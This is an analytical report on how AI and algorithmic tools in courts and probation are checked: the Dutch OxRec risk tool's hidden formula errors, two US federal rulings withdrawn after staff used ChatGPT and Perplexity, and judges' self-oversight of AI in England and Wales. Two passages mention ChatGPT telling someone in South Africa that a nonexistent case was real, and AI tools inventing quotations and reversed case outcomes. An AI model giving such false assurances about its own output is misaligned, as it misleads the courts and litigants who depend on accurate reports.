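Their training gave them another reason to ignore their doubts. A podcast from the service's own academy told them that their judgement without OxRec was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also said that if the tool gave a low risk and the officer thought it was medium, the officer could check whether the percentage was only one or two points below the limit for medium, and adjust the professional judgement accordingly. In the inspectorate's simulation, the general score was wrong by about five points on average, so officers who followed this advice would have been relying on differences much smaller than the tool's errors.

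Other training material told officers that the score only supported their judgement and that they could depart from it. The inspectorate interviewed just five officers, who said they gave OxRec as much weight as their own view and had to think and explain less because of it. Some also said they could certainly depart from the score.

The officers' final judgement matched OxRec 78% of the time. As in Dane County, the rate of agreement alone does not show how much the score influenced the officers. A Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam study cited by the inspectorate gives better evidence. It found that the OxRec score and the criminal record had the most influence on officers' judgements of general risk, and that OxRec mattered most of all for violence. Automation bias was hard to find among American judges, but it seems more plausible among Dutch probation officers, who write their reports before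 the judge decides.

Judges and defence lawyers had even less information. They saw a percentage and a risk class in an otherwise careful report, and nobody can detect a swapped formula from a single case.

The formula for OxRec was public, unlike the one for COMPAS, so a lawyer could in principle have recalculated a client's score. Doing so required all thirteen answers, the Dutch definitions, the Dutch correction and some reason to suspect the software. People outside prison whose scores were too high had the best reason to complain, but they had no sign that anything was wrong. Prisoners whose scores were too low had no reason to complain. Publishing a formula makes checking possible, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking or guarantee that the software uses the published formula.

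The inspectorate did have that job. It also had access to the code, the design documents and the record of past changes, which let it date the faults to 2018. This was patrol oversight, although the public criticism of 2020 had helped draw the inspectorate's attention to OxRec. Because it inspected the adviser rather than the judge, it did not have to examine any judge's reasoning, and judicial independence was no obstacle.

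The same inspection covered three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Their software contained no errors, and officers could see how many points each answer had added. But they saw only a risk class, not a percentage, and the classes were not comparable with OxRec's. A risk of 19.6% is the start of "high" on STATIC-99R, one of the three tools, but "low" on OxRec's general scale. A judge who reads both words in one report could easily misunderstand them.

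### The replies

Jessica Westerik, a director of Reclassering Nederland, replied for all three organisations. She called the conclusions "both confronting and valuable", according to ANP's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*. She understood that they could raise doubts about the service's risk tools. On discrimination, she told NOS that the service wanted to distinguish between people only where this was demonstrably important for assessing risk. That standard is reasonable, but the service had not yet met it for income or neighbourhood.

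A spokeswoman for the Council for the Judiciary, which represents the Dutch courts, told the news agency ANP that probation advice must be reliable. She pointed out that judges weigh all the facts and circumstances, and that the advice is only part of what they base a sentence on. This makes it less likely that a wrong score decided many cases by itself. But a judge could not have learned from the other facts in a file that the score was wrong, so even a careful judge would have taken the wrong score into account.

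The ministry defended the system in a similar way. State Secretary Rutte, Van Bruggen's predecessor, wrote in *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) that nobody could establish afterwards whether the faults had changed the advice, let alone the decisions. He argued that advice always rested on a human judgement, which nobody could reconstruct. A week earlier, his officials had noted in *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to detain a suspect before trial.

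Rutte was right that nobody can rerun an officer's thinking, but it should be possible to recalculate the scores. The inspectorate thought the service could have retrained OxRec on the data it had collected since 2018, which suggests that many of the old answers still exist. Recalculating the scores would show how many real reports were affected, whereas the 21% figure is based on imaginary people. It would also identify the prisoners and suspects whose class had been wrong, so that their lawyers could decide whether it had mattered. When Coenradie asked whether the ministry knew of anyone who had demonstrably received an unjustly heavier punishment because of a risk tool, Van Bruggen answered no, but nobody had looked for such cases.

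### The pause and the repairs

The inspectorate warned the heads of the probation organisations in July 2025, and the ministry learned of the preliminary findings around the same time. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. Rutte's letter mentions "some adjustments" to the software but names only that correction, so it is unclear whether the service also corrected the rule for prisoners who had served less than six months.

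The service did not stop using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate's report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have run it about 25,000 more times between the warning and the pause. Van Bruggen told Struijs that an earlier pause would not have been responsible, because the service first had to agree on new ways of working. The inspectorate thought it logical to suspend OxRec if the service could not repair it quickly, but acknowledged the service's warning that suspension would cause serious operational problems.

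During the pause, officers still assess the risk of reoffending, using their structured questionnaire and measures such as a check by a colleague. The service now relies on officers' judgement, which its podcast compared to tossing a coin. The comparison was probably unfair, because the questionnaire covers nine areas of a person's life. A colleague may catch careless reasoning, but probably won't notice information missing from the file they both read.

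The service intends to bring OxRec back after checking all of its software and investigating possible discrimination. It has also commissioned the privacy assessment that it should have had from the start. The inspectorate asked for a progress report every six months and, according to Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026), would check the improvements at the same interval. This is a clear improvement on the previous seven years, when there was no deadline for another review. The inspectorate also recommended retraining the model periodically and testing the software after every change. Whether OxRec counts as AI under EU law remains disputed, but these tests are worth doing either way.

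The Dutch government also has a public algorithm register, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. OxRec was not in it when the inspectorate investigated, though the service planned to add its risk tools by the end of 2025. Rutte wrote that the high-risk AI systems and other algorithms with a significant impact used under his ministry had been in the register since then. A register helps journalists and researchers find out which tools exist, but listing OxRec would have done little about its main fault, because every probation report already mentioned the tool and its formula was public. Entries would be more useful if they gave the date and result of the last software test, because readers could at least see when that information was missing.

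Rutte and Van Bruggen both promised parliament a report in autumn 2026 on the repairs, and Van Bruggen said it would also cover how any changes affected public safety. The report had apparently not appeared by early October.

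## American judges and generative AI: two withdrawn rulings and what followed

The errors in two American rulings of summer 2025 were much easier to see than the faults in OxRec, which lasted seven years because nobody could see them in a single report. Court staff had used generative AI to help prepare both rulings, and lawyers found the errors within two days in one case and about three weeks in the other. Both judges withdrew their rulings on 23 July. The public waited another three months for an explanation, because nobody was in a good position to demand one.

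### Judge Neals and the intern

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against CorMedix, a drug company. On 22 July, Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, sent him a list of errors in the ruling. Senator Charles Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, later went through the list in a letter to Neals, which is the fullest public account of it (Grassley 2025). The ruling quoted two statements by the defendants about manufacturing that were not in the cited sources. It also attributed quotations to earlier decisions that did not contain them, and stated that judges had refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed.

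The reversed outcomes were probably the most harmful errors, because they made decisions that went the other way look like support for the ruling.

Lichtman told Judge Neals that the company was not asking him to reconsider, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Neals withdrew the ruling the next day, and on 19 August he issued a new one that also refused to dismiss the case. The unchanged result suggests that the errors had not determined the original outcome, although a judge who has already announced a result may be reluctant to change it.

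Neals (2025) explained the episode in a letter of 20 October. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Neals had banned generative AI for research and drafting, but had told his staff only orally. Drafts in his office normally went through several reviews, including a check with citation software. This draft went onto the docket, the court's public record of the case, before any of those reviews.

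That explanation does not fully account for the two statements falsely attributed to the defendants. They concerned what the company had told investors, which is a question of fact, and legal research would not normally produce them. Grassley had asked for the cause of each error, but Neals gave one general cause for all of them.

### Judge Wingate and the clerk

On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate, of the federal court in southern Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order (a short-term emergency order) against a new state law restricting diversity programmes in public education. Grassley (2025) listed the order's errors in a letter to Wingate. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the law, and made factual claims that the record did not support. It also referred to declarations (written witness statements) from four people who appear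 nowhere in the case.

Lawyers on both sides noticed the mistakes, according to the Magnolia Tribune, a Mississippi news site. Two days after the order, the state attorney general's office consulted the plaintiffs and asked for a correction. The next day, Wingate replaced the order with a version that carried the original date. The state's lawyers then asked him to put the first version back on the docket and clarify what had happened. He refused on 1 August, called the mistakes "clerical" and wrote that "No further explanation is warranted."

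He gave an explanation anyway in October. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk, a lawyer who works in a judge's office, had used Perplexity, an AI service that searches for sources before it answers, to compile public information from the docket. As in New Jersey, an early draft had gone out without the usual review. Searching for sources ought to make hallucinations less common, but if the false names came from Perplexity, as Wingate's account implies, it did not prevent them.

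Wingate also explained that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, rather than an error in the core legal reasoning. This stretches the word well beyond its usual meaning, which is a slip such as writing the wrong year in a case number, as Wingate did twice in the same letter. A judge who issues an emergency order needs evidence that somebody will suffer harm without it, and declarations are a common form of that evidence.

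### Would the new checks have caught the errors?

Both judges already had several layers of review, but in each case someone docketed a draft that had bypassed them. More layers will help only if drafts can no longer bypass them. Neither judge described a change that would stop someone from docketing a draft without his approval. The judges also did not say who had docketed the false rulings, or whether they had read them beforehand.

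Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. His staff also print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Anyone comparing such printouts with the New Jersey ruling would have found its false quotations and reversed outcomes. The printouts would have helped much less with Wingate's own order, because its known errors were about the parties, the witnesses and the statute. The second clerk could catch those only by checking the draft against the case file.

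Neals put his ban in writing, pending a policy for all federal courts, and says he has strengthened his reviews. A written rule is harder to misunderstand, but the intern had broken both the oral rule and the law school's strict policy. Neals did not describe how he would detect another breach.

The ban's limits are also unclear. Neals forbids generating text for a ruling but regards the use of ordinary research tools with built-in AI as unavoidable. The citation software in both judges' offices contains AI, and both judges say their clerks verify its work. An intern who asks a legal database a question and gets a paragraph of generated prose may not know whether the ban applies.

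### Who could make a judge explain?

In the summer, Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, said that the judges could not be compelled to explain the withdrawn rulings and were unlikely to face discipline if they kept silent, according to Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*. "We may never know what happened," she said.

Lawyers who make the same mistake have no such choice. In September 2025, a magistrate judge in another of Wingate's cases ordered a lawyer who had filed a brief citing non-existent authorities to explain under oath how they got there and how the lawyer would avoid repeating the mistake. Two months earlier, a federal judge had removed three lawyers from a case over AI-generated citations. The nearest equivalent to this oversight for judges is review by an appeal court, but both rulings were taken off the docket before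 one could examine them.

Grassley wrote to both judges on 6 October and asked for answers within a week. They replied after two weeks, in letters to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which forwarded them to him. The judges thus avoided answering directly to a politician, but Grassley still got most of what he had asked for.

He could see only what the judges chose to tell him. He had no ChatGPT or Perplexity logs and no sworn statement from the intern or the clerk. He had asked for a precise account of how staff had used each tool, and got about a sentence on each. He could also do little about a bad answer. His committee can hold hearings and propose laws, but it cannot correct a ruling, and Congress's penalty for an individual judge is impeachment, which is far too severe for an unreviewed draft.

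Grassley's staff wrote in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* that the judges had introduced their new checks "in response to Grassley's oversight", but the judges' letters date the changes to the incidents themselves. Nobody outside their offices can confirm either version. The inquiry clearly did produce the explanation that Wingate had refused to give the parties in his courtroom.

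Grassley also made mistakes, of a kind people made long before ChatGPT and that even a careful office sometimes misses. He told Neals that the new ruling never mentioned the withdrawn one, and Neals replied by quoting a footnote that did. That footnote describes a preliminary draft issued by accident but omits the false quotations and the AI. In a footnote to the same letter, Grassley wrongly named Wingate as the judge in the CorMedix case.

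A more serious problem with relying on a senator is the risk of partisanship. Grassley is a Republican, and Wingate's order had blocked a law that a Republican state government wanted. Grassley properly asked about the drafting and not the result. A less scrupulous chairman could put the same nine questions to every judge who ruled against his party, and the judges would find it awkward to refuse.

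The Administrative Office posed less of a threat to judicial independence, but it was also a weaker check. Its director, Robert Conrad, did not assess either ruling in his covering letter. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it knew "anecdotally" of cases in which judges had acted against suspected AI use in court filings, but that it did not track them systematically. It mentioned no count of errors in judges' own rulings, and without one the office will have difficulty telling whether its advice is working.

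### Guidance the public has not seen

The Administrative Office sent its interim guidance on AI to every federal court on 31 July 2025, eight days after the two withdrawals and the day before Wingate declined to explain. It did not publish the guidance, so outsiders know its contents mainly from Conrad's letter to Grassley and a passage that Neals quoted.

According to Conrad, the guidance cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including the decision itself, and urges extreme caution on novel legal questions. Under the guidance, users should verify everything the software produces, remain accountable for it, and consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. Courts should consider defining the tasks for which staff may use approved tools. The guidance is temporary, and its stated aim is to permit experiments while protecting the courts' integrity and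 independence.

This advice is sensible, but it would probably not have prevented either incident. Neals already had a stricter rule, and both judges already required staff to check citations. Staff skipped those checks, and the Administrative Office described no procedure for detecting such lapses. Keeping the guidance private slightly worsens the problem, because a lawyer who suspects that a judge ignored it cannot quote it. It is unclear what the secrecy protects, since judges in England and Wales publish their guidance.

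A task force that Conrad set up in 2025 wrote the guidance. Its chairman, the appeals judge Sidney Thomas, described its progress in September 2026, after a meeting of the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on Reuters, reports that the group has 24 members, has identified more than 60 issues, from information security to probation, and has made 30 recommendations, including the July 2025 guidance. Thomas expected more within the next year, after which the subject would go to the Judicial Conference. More than a year after the two rulings, the federal courts were still working with the interim guidance.

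Thomas was keen on some uses that attract less attention than drafting. In the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, people without lawyers brought 49% of appeals in the previous year. Many wrote their papers by hand, and the court uses AI to turn the handwriting into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also use AI to check tens of thousands of appeal documents against their formatting and filing rules. Jeffrey Sutton, a Sixth Circuit judge, said that the software does not reject appeals and that the clerk's office asks people to correct and refile their documents.

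The filing check has a good safeguard, because someone wrongly asked to refile will know about the request and can object. The transcription has a weaker one, because if the software misreads a word in a prisoner's handwritten appeal, the prisoner may never see the typed version. Sending the prisoner that version with a request to report mistakes would take little effort, and it would be checked by the one person who knows what the page was supposed to say.

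### How many judges use AI?

The best figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Northwestern University researchers working with the New York City Bar Association. They drew a stratified random sample of 502 from 1,738 federal judges, sampling separately from groups such as bankruptcy judges and appeals judges so that each would appear. They emailed the questions in late 2025, and 112 judges replied, a response rate of 22.3%.

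More than 60% of those judges had used an AI tool in their work at least once. Only 22.4%, about 25 people, used one weekly or daily, and over a third had never used any of the tools in the survey, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). About a third allowed their staff to use AI. Legal research was the most common purpose.

With so few replies, chance alone leaves a wide margin. If the 112 were a simple random sample, the true share of weekly or daily users could reasonably be anywhere from about 16% to 31%. The bigger worry is the 390 judges who did not answer. If they used AI regularly only half as often as those who replied, the share in the whole sample would be

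0.223 × 22.4% + 0.777 × 11.2% ≈ 14%

The survey could also have the opposite bias and understate how many judges use AI. The letters from Neals and Wingate came out in October 2025, and a judge who had been quietly using ChatGPT might not have wanted to discuss it that autumn. The survey is still better evidence than the alternatives. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a National Center for State Courts study in which every participating judge used generative AI, but the researchers had picked those judges because they were early adopters.

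The federal courts have their own, larger survey, which covered nearly 1,000 judges according to Overley (2026), a Law360 reporter. The findings their rule-makers have cited are about deepfakes, meaning fabricated recordings or images that parties might offer as evidence. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, only fifteen judges said they had dealt with a deepfake, though a majority wanted a rule on the subject. Those answers do not show how often judges use AI themselves.

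Both 2025 incidents began with staff. The figure for staff permission is therefore more worrying than the figure for judges' own use, since Neals would presumably have told a researcher that his staff did not use generative AI.

### State courts

State courts hear far more cases than federal courts and have more reason to want help. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that speakers at a Stanford conference described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings and three-quarters of litigants appearing without a lawyer. Litigants' lawyers caught the errors in the New Jersey and Mississippi rulings. When neither side has a lawyer, a false quotation is much more likely to go unnoticed.

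There is little evidence on how state judges use AI. Yvonne Campos, a judge in San Diego, told the conference that a survey of 135 judges in her county had a response rate of 10% to 12%, or about 15 people. Most judges were unwilling to discuss the subject, and several who had tried AI stopped using it after it produced inaccurate information. Stopping is reasonable, but it doesn't warn other judges unless someone records the errors.

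Campos also described *Campos v. Munoz*, a California appeal decision of March 2026. By her account, the appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the parties' citations. She took the decision as a warning that judges can be disciplined for signing AI-generated work unchecked. That is one judge's reading, and an appeal court's rebuke does not by itself lead to a penalty, because a separate commission disciplines judges in California.

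The case shows that AI errors can enter a ruling through a lawyer's draft, a risk the federal responses largely miss. American judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side's lawyer, so a judge who has never used ChatGPT can sign an order containing a hallucination. A ban on AI in the judge's office would not prevent this, but printing and reading every cited case would help, whoever wrote the draft. Unlike in the federal incidents, an appeal court did the checking in California and criticised the judge in a public ruling, so other judges can learn from it without a senator having to intervene.

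Some courts have started to buy software made for judges. The company Learned Hand offers a legal AI platform that the Michigan Supreme Court has adopted and Los Angeles has piloted. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, told the Stanford conference that eight out of ten state court hearings suffer delays. Delays are a fair reason to want such a tool, though Klapper, who sells it, could be expected to emphasise them.

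An official tool has a large advantage over a chatbot that an intern opens in another window, because the court knows it is there and can negotiate what it may inspect before signing the contract. Useful terms include a record of what staff asked and what the software answered, permission to test it on closed cases, and notice whenever the company changes the underlying model, so that the court can repeat the test. Judges who volunteer for a pilot can report whether they like the software, but somebody else should compare its summaries with the files and count the errors.

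The National Center for State Courts has built a practice environment where judges can try AI tools before using them in court. Judges can learn there how a tool tends to behave without harming a litigant, but those who choose their own exercises may miss the mistakes that are hardest to notice.

### Stricter rules for the parties than for the judge

American courts have meanwhile been considering how to test AI output when a party offers it as evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires an expert witness to rely on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and to apply those methods reliably. A party could avoid these requirements by presenting a program's output without an expert, perhaps through a technician who ran the program without knowing how it works. Proposed rule 707 would prevent this by applying the same standard to the output itself.

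The judiciary published a first version for comment in August 2025. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already offering such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Other commenters saw no problem to solve yet, and most thought that the original phrase "machine-generated" covered too much. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the committee chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, sets out a revised draft. The draft would normally require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the result, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

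The notes to the draft list good questions for an auditor. Do the training data represent the population involved in the case? Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances? What records does it keep, and can someone reproduce its output? Has anyone independent of the developer evaluated it, and can the opposing side get access to it? If nobody can explain how the system works, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, although validation studies showing a low error rate could justify admitting it.

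None of this would apply to a tool the judge uses in private. The table compares the draft rule with the interim guidance as the Administrative Office summarised it for Grassley.

| | AI output a party offers at trial (draft rule 707) | AI output in the judge's office (2025 guidance) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the other side | Party must give reasonable notice | Judge should consider disclosure |
| Showing that the tool is reliable | Party must prove it, ordinarily through an expert | User should verify each output |
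| Validation in similar circumstances | Judge should consider it | Not mentioned |
| Access for opponents and outside evaluators | Judge should consider it | Not mentioned |
| Deciding objections | Judge, after hearing both sides | No procedure mentioned |

Part of this difference is reasonable. A party offers evidence to win, and a jury may be too impressed by a computer. A judge is supposed to be neutral and has to give reasons that the losing side can challenge. Judges have also long relied on private memos from their clerks, who don't have to prove their reliability to the parties.

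A judge can ask a clerk where a quotation came from and expect a truthful answer, but when someone in South Africa asked ChatGPT the same question, it replied that a nonexistent case was real. One of the reasons Furman's committee gave for concern was that nobody can cross-examine an AI process, which is as true in the judge's office as in the courtroom. The committee's questions about validation and independent evaluation could also be asked about a judge's summarising tool. An outside evaluator could answer them once for the whole federal judiciary, using closed files.

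The draft rule would also not have covered risk scores like the one in Loomis's case, because the Federal Rules of Evidence do not bind state courts and generally do not apply at sentencing. If the same standard had applied, Wisconsin would ordinarily have had to produce an expert who could explain how COMPAS worked.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send rule 707 forward or publish the revised draft. It wanted technology experts to examine the draft first, and scheduled a symposium for October to ask whether the courts needed a rule at all. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

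## England and Wales: a judiciary that oversees its own tools

Unlike the American federal courts, the judges of England and Wales have published their rules on AI. They have also made themselves the only body that oversees the AI tools they use. Senior judges approve the tools, run the pilots, speak publicly about the benefits and hear any concerns.

### From guidance to a position statement

A group of judges from different courts wrote the first guidance, which came out in December 2023 and called generative AI a "potentially useful secondary tool", according to Legal Futures' *Generative AI could be useful “secondary tool”, judges told*. At the time judges had only public chatbots. They were to switch off chat history where they could and report any leak of confidential information.

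The April 2025 version of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's AI guidance has a section on Copilot Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that judges can use inside eJudiciary, their secure computer system. The next version, from October 2025, omits that section. It has more on hallucinations and bias in training data, and it covers clerks and other support staff as well as judges.

The October version recommends AI for summaries, presentations and emails, but not for legal research or analysis. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary also suggests that AI tools may be best for "non-definitive confirmation" of something. This advice looks doubtful, because ChatGPT confirmed a case that did not exist when the South African judge asked about it. English judges must still check final material against authoritative legal sources, so they have little need to ask a chatbot first.

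On 9 October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, added the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. While the guidance is for individual judges and their staff, the statement is for the senior judges who adopt the tools, together with officials from the Ministry of Justice and from HMCTS, the government agency that runs the courts. It contains five core principles, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026). The first, that judges' use of AI must not undermine the rule of law or the integrity of the justice system, is uncontroversial but too general to test software against.

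The statement's detailed rules are easier to apply. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* reports these:

- AI may not decide the outcome of a case, or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion.
- The responsible judge must review, verify and approve all AI-generated material used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it.
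- Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK, protect it to a business standard and have no access to the web.

Disabling web access makes it harder for a confidential draft to leak, but it also prevents the tool from looking up cases it has not been given. A part-time judge quoted in Rozenberg's *Judging AI* found the secure Copilot "not very adept" and worse than the big commercial models at finding sources of law, probably because its access is restricted. This is a small loss for judges who follow the advice against using AI for research.

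### Can a judge verify every output?

The judiciary has piloted tools for summaries, transcripts, redaction, plain-language writing, chronologies, document analysis and administrative work. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the pilots also tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. Those are the right things to test, but neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports an error rate for any of the tools, so an outsider cannot tell whether the tools performed well.

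The duty to verify every output is very demanding if judges take it literally. To verify a transcript of a five-hour hearing, somebody has to listen to five hours of recording. A court would more likely check the disputed passages and perhaps a random sample, which may be sensible but is not verification of every output. A measured error rate would help a court decide how large the sample should be. Law Society Gazette's *HMCTS to study generating court transcripts with AI* (2026) reports that HMCTS will measure the error rate of its transcription system, Justice Transcribe, by testing it on Crown Court proceedings. HMCTS also built the system, so the result would be more convincing if somebody else counted the errors.

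Using software to summarise a file saves a judge little time unless the judge ignores the guidance, which requires reading the whole file. In an invented example, a judge needs four hours to read a file and one hour to summarise it. Software writes the summary in seconds, and the judge takes 20 minutes to check it. A judge who still reads the whole file saves 40 minutes, while one who reads only the summary saves nearly five hours.

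The government would like some of those larger savings. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge who reviewed the criminal courts for it, suggested that courts could rely on AI summaries of witness statements when making case management decisions, according to Nation.Cymru's *Justice Secretary David Lammy to push for more use of AI* (2026). These decisions concern how a case proceeds, such as its timetable, so a mistake usually does less harm than one in a verdict. But a judge who relied on the summary instead of the statements would break the judiciary's own rule.

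Judge Christopher McNall of the tax tribunal showed in 2025 how a judge can use AI summaries properly. In *Evans v HMRC*, a dispute with the tax authority, he had to decide whether one side should disclose documents. He stated in his decision that he had used Copilot Chat to summarise the papers, treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He had not used AI for legal research and had made the decision himself.

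He also explained that the case suited this approach because there was no hearing, the arguments were all in writing, and he did not have to judge anyone's honesty. This made his work unusually easy to check, because both sides had the same papers and could compare his account of their arguments with what they had written. His disclosure was voluntary, since English judges have no general duty to describe their preparatory work. A judge who had used Copilot carelessly could have kept quiet, so voluntary disclosure is likely to reveal mostly careful users.

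Once Birss has finished writing a judgment, he uploads it to the judiciary's secure chatbot, which checks it for inconsistencies. He finds that the chatbot is not always right but often helps him make a ruling clearer, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). This is probably one of the safest uses of generative AI in a court. The judge has already read the file and worked out the reasons, so he is well placed to reject a bad suggestion, and if the chatbot misses an inconsistency, the judgment is no worse than before. The main danger is that a judge who expects the software to catch mistakes might proofread less carefully.

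Using AI to anonymise judgments, mostly in family cases, carries more risk. According to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026), the judge writes the ruling in the normal way, then the AI suggests changes to hide people's identities, which the judge can accept or reject. A judge can easily reject an unnecessary change. The harmful error is a missed identifying detail, such as the name of a child's school left in paragraph 60. Because it won't appear in the list of suggestions, the judge has to reread the whole ruling looking for such details.

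### The steering group

The position statement, as quoted by the news site Legal Cheek, says a central steering group will be "the sole route for oversight" of the tools' development, piloting and deployment, and also the route for escalating concerns.

The lead AI judge, who in October 2026 was Birss, chairs the group. The reports on the statement by Rose, Scottish Legal News and Legal Cheek name no other member and mention nothing that the group will publish. The group assesses the legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use can go ahead, so it can keep a tool away from judges. It can presumably withdraw one too, since it oversees deployment, but none of the three reports describes it refusing or withdrawing anything. It is not an appeal court, so a litigant harmed by a bad summary would still have to appeal, probably without knowing that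 the summary existed.

Some people outside the judiciary must see part of this work, because senior judges adopt the tools together with officials from HMCTS and the ministry. Parliament gets a more general account. In June 2026 the head of the judiciary, Lady Chief Justice Carr, told a House of Lords committee that England and Wales had "a better grip than nearly any other jurisdiction in the world" on AI. Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026) reports that she pointed to the guidance, which the judiciary had produced early and updated regularly. She may well be right about the guidance, but good guidance is weak evidence that judges follow it or that the tools work. The peers had never seen error rates, so they could not have asked her about them.

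Birss has also chaired a much more open group, set up by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, to look at lawyers' use of AI in court documents. The Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents* lists the group's members, who include a solicitor, a barrister, a lay representative, and people from the Bar Council and the Law Society, which represent barristers and solicitors respectively. The group published an interim report and asked for comments before it finished. However, its terms of reference did not cover judges' own use of AI, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026).

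An earlier Lord Chief Justice, Lord Burnett, had also brought in an outsider, the academic Richard Susskind, to chair a ten-person group that advised senior judges on AI. Neither group had power over the judges' software, but both show that the judiciary can work with outsiders on AI, and publish their names, without letting anyone direct a judge.

### The case for self-oversight

Independence is the best argument for leaving oversight with the judges. The government is a party to many cases, such as challenges to ministers' decisions, and public prosecutors bring most criminal cases in the Crown Court. If a ministry chose the judges' software and could inspect how they used it, a litigant suing that ministry would have good reason to worry. Ministers accept this, and *Courts* (Levitt, 2025), a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question about AI safeguards, begins by pointing out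 that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies.

A judiciary that controls its tools can also refuse them. In June 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced a trial of AI assistants for Crown Court judges, whose planned uses included legal research, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. The judiciary's guidance advises against using AI to find law that a judge cannot verify independently. The ministry may have a better tool in mind than a public chatbot, perhaps one that searches a reliable legal database, but the steering group can insist on seeing the evidence first.

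Judges also know the work. An engineer comparing summaries with files might count a misspelt name and an omitted retraction as one error each, while a judge knows that the second could send somebody to prison. But few judges know how to design a test with planted errors or work out how many errors to plant. Their knowledge of the work is therefore a stronger reason to include judges on the steering group than to have only judges on it.

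The last advantage is speed. The judiciary issued three versions of its guidance in 22 months. The Civil Justice Council's group took 21 months, from January 2025 to 29 October 2026, to reach recommendations that others must now put into effect. Some of that time went on consultation. Many of those consulted were worried about people without lawyers using AI, and the group recommended urgent guidance for them even though the subject was outside its terms. A faster group without outsiders might have missed this.

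### The case against

The same people adopt, promote and assess the tools. Birss put a paragraph from ChatGPT into a judgment in 2023 and called the chatbot "jolly useful". He has since said that AI makes his judgments better, issued the position statement and become chair of the group that decides which tools are safe. Sir Geoffrey Vos expects lawyers and judges to use AI in every aspect of their work, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026). Birss was due to succeed Vos as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, in November 2026.

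None of this suggests bad faith. Birss has used AI, and a lead judge who had never tried it would be worse at the job. The position statement is also more cautious than an enthusiast might have wanted, since it doesn't allow AI to decide cases. But personal experience is a poor way to find the most important faults, because a judge notices the inconsistencies a chatbot catches but usually not the ones it misses. The developers of OxRec and the Dutch probation service didn't mean to deceive anyone either, and the swapped formulas still went unnoticed for seven years.

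The problem is worse because the group is the only route for oversight. A judge who finds a fault must report it to the people who approved the tool, and they would then have to admit that their assessment had missed something. A part-time judge hoping for a permanent post may also hesitate to criticise software that the most senior judges have praised.

The courts expect lawyers' use of AI to be regulated. In *Ayinde*, a 2025 ruling on false citations, the senior judge Dame Victoria Sharp wrote that the use of AI needs an appropriate degree of oversight "within a regulatory framework", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council working group on use of AI*. Lawyers in England and Wales answer to professional regulators that do not choose their software, but the steering group has no comparable regulator.

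Judicial independence is a good reason to keep a judge's drafts and questions to a chatbot away from officials, but it is not a reason to withhold from the public how many errors a pilot found in 500 summaries of closed cases. Publishing that figure would not reveal how a judge was likely to rule, and it would let outsiders assess the steering group's decisions.

### An expert commission or a single regulator

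In a 2019 lecture, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, the Supreme Court justice Lord Sales proposed an independent commission of programmers, helped by lawyers and ethicists, to examine important algorithms in the public interest. The commission could see commercially sensitive code if it kept the code confidential, and it would publish as much of its findings as possible. Lord Sales was thinking of algorithms in government and business generally, not judges' own tools, but he expected the courts, among others, to use the commission's expertise.

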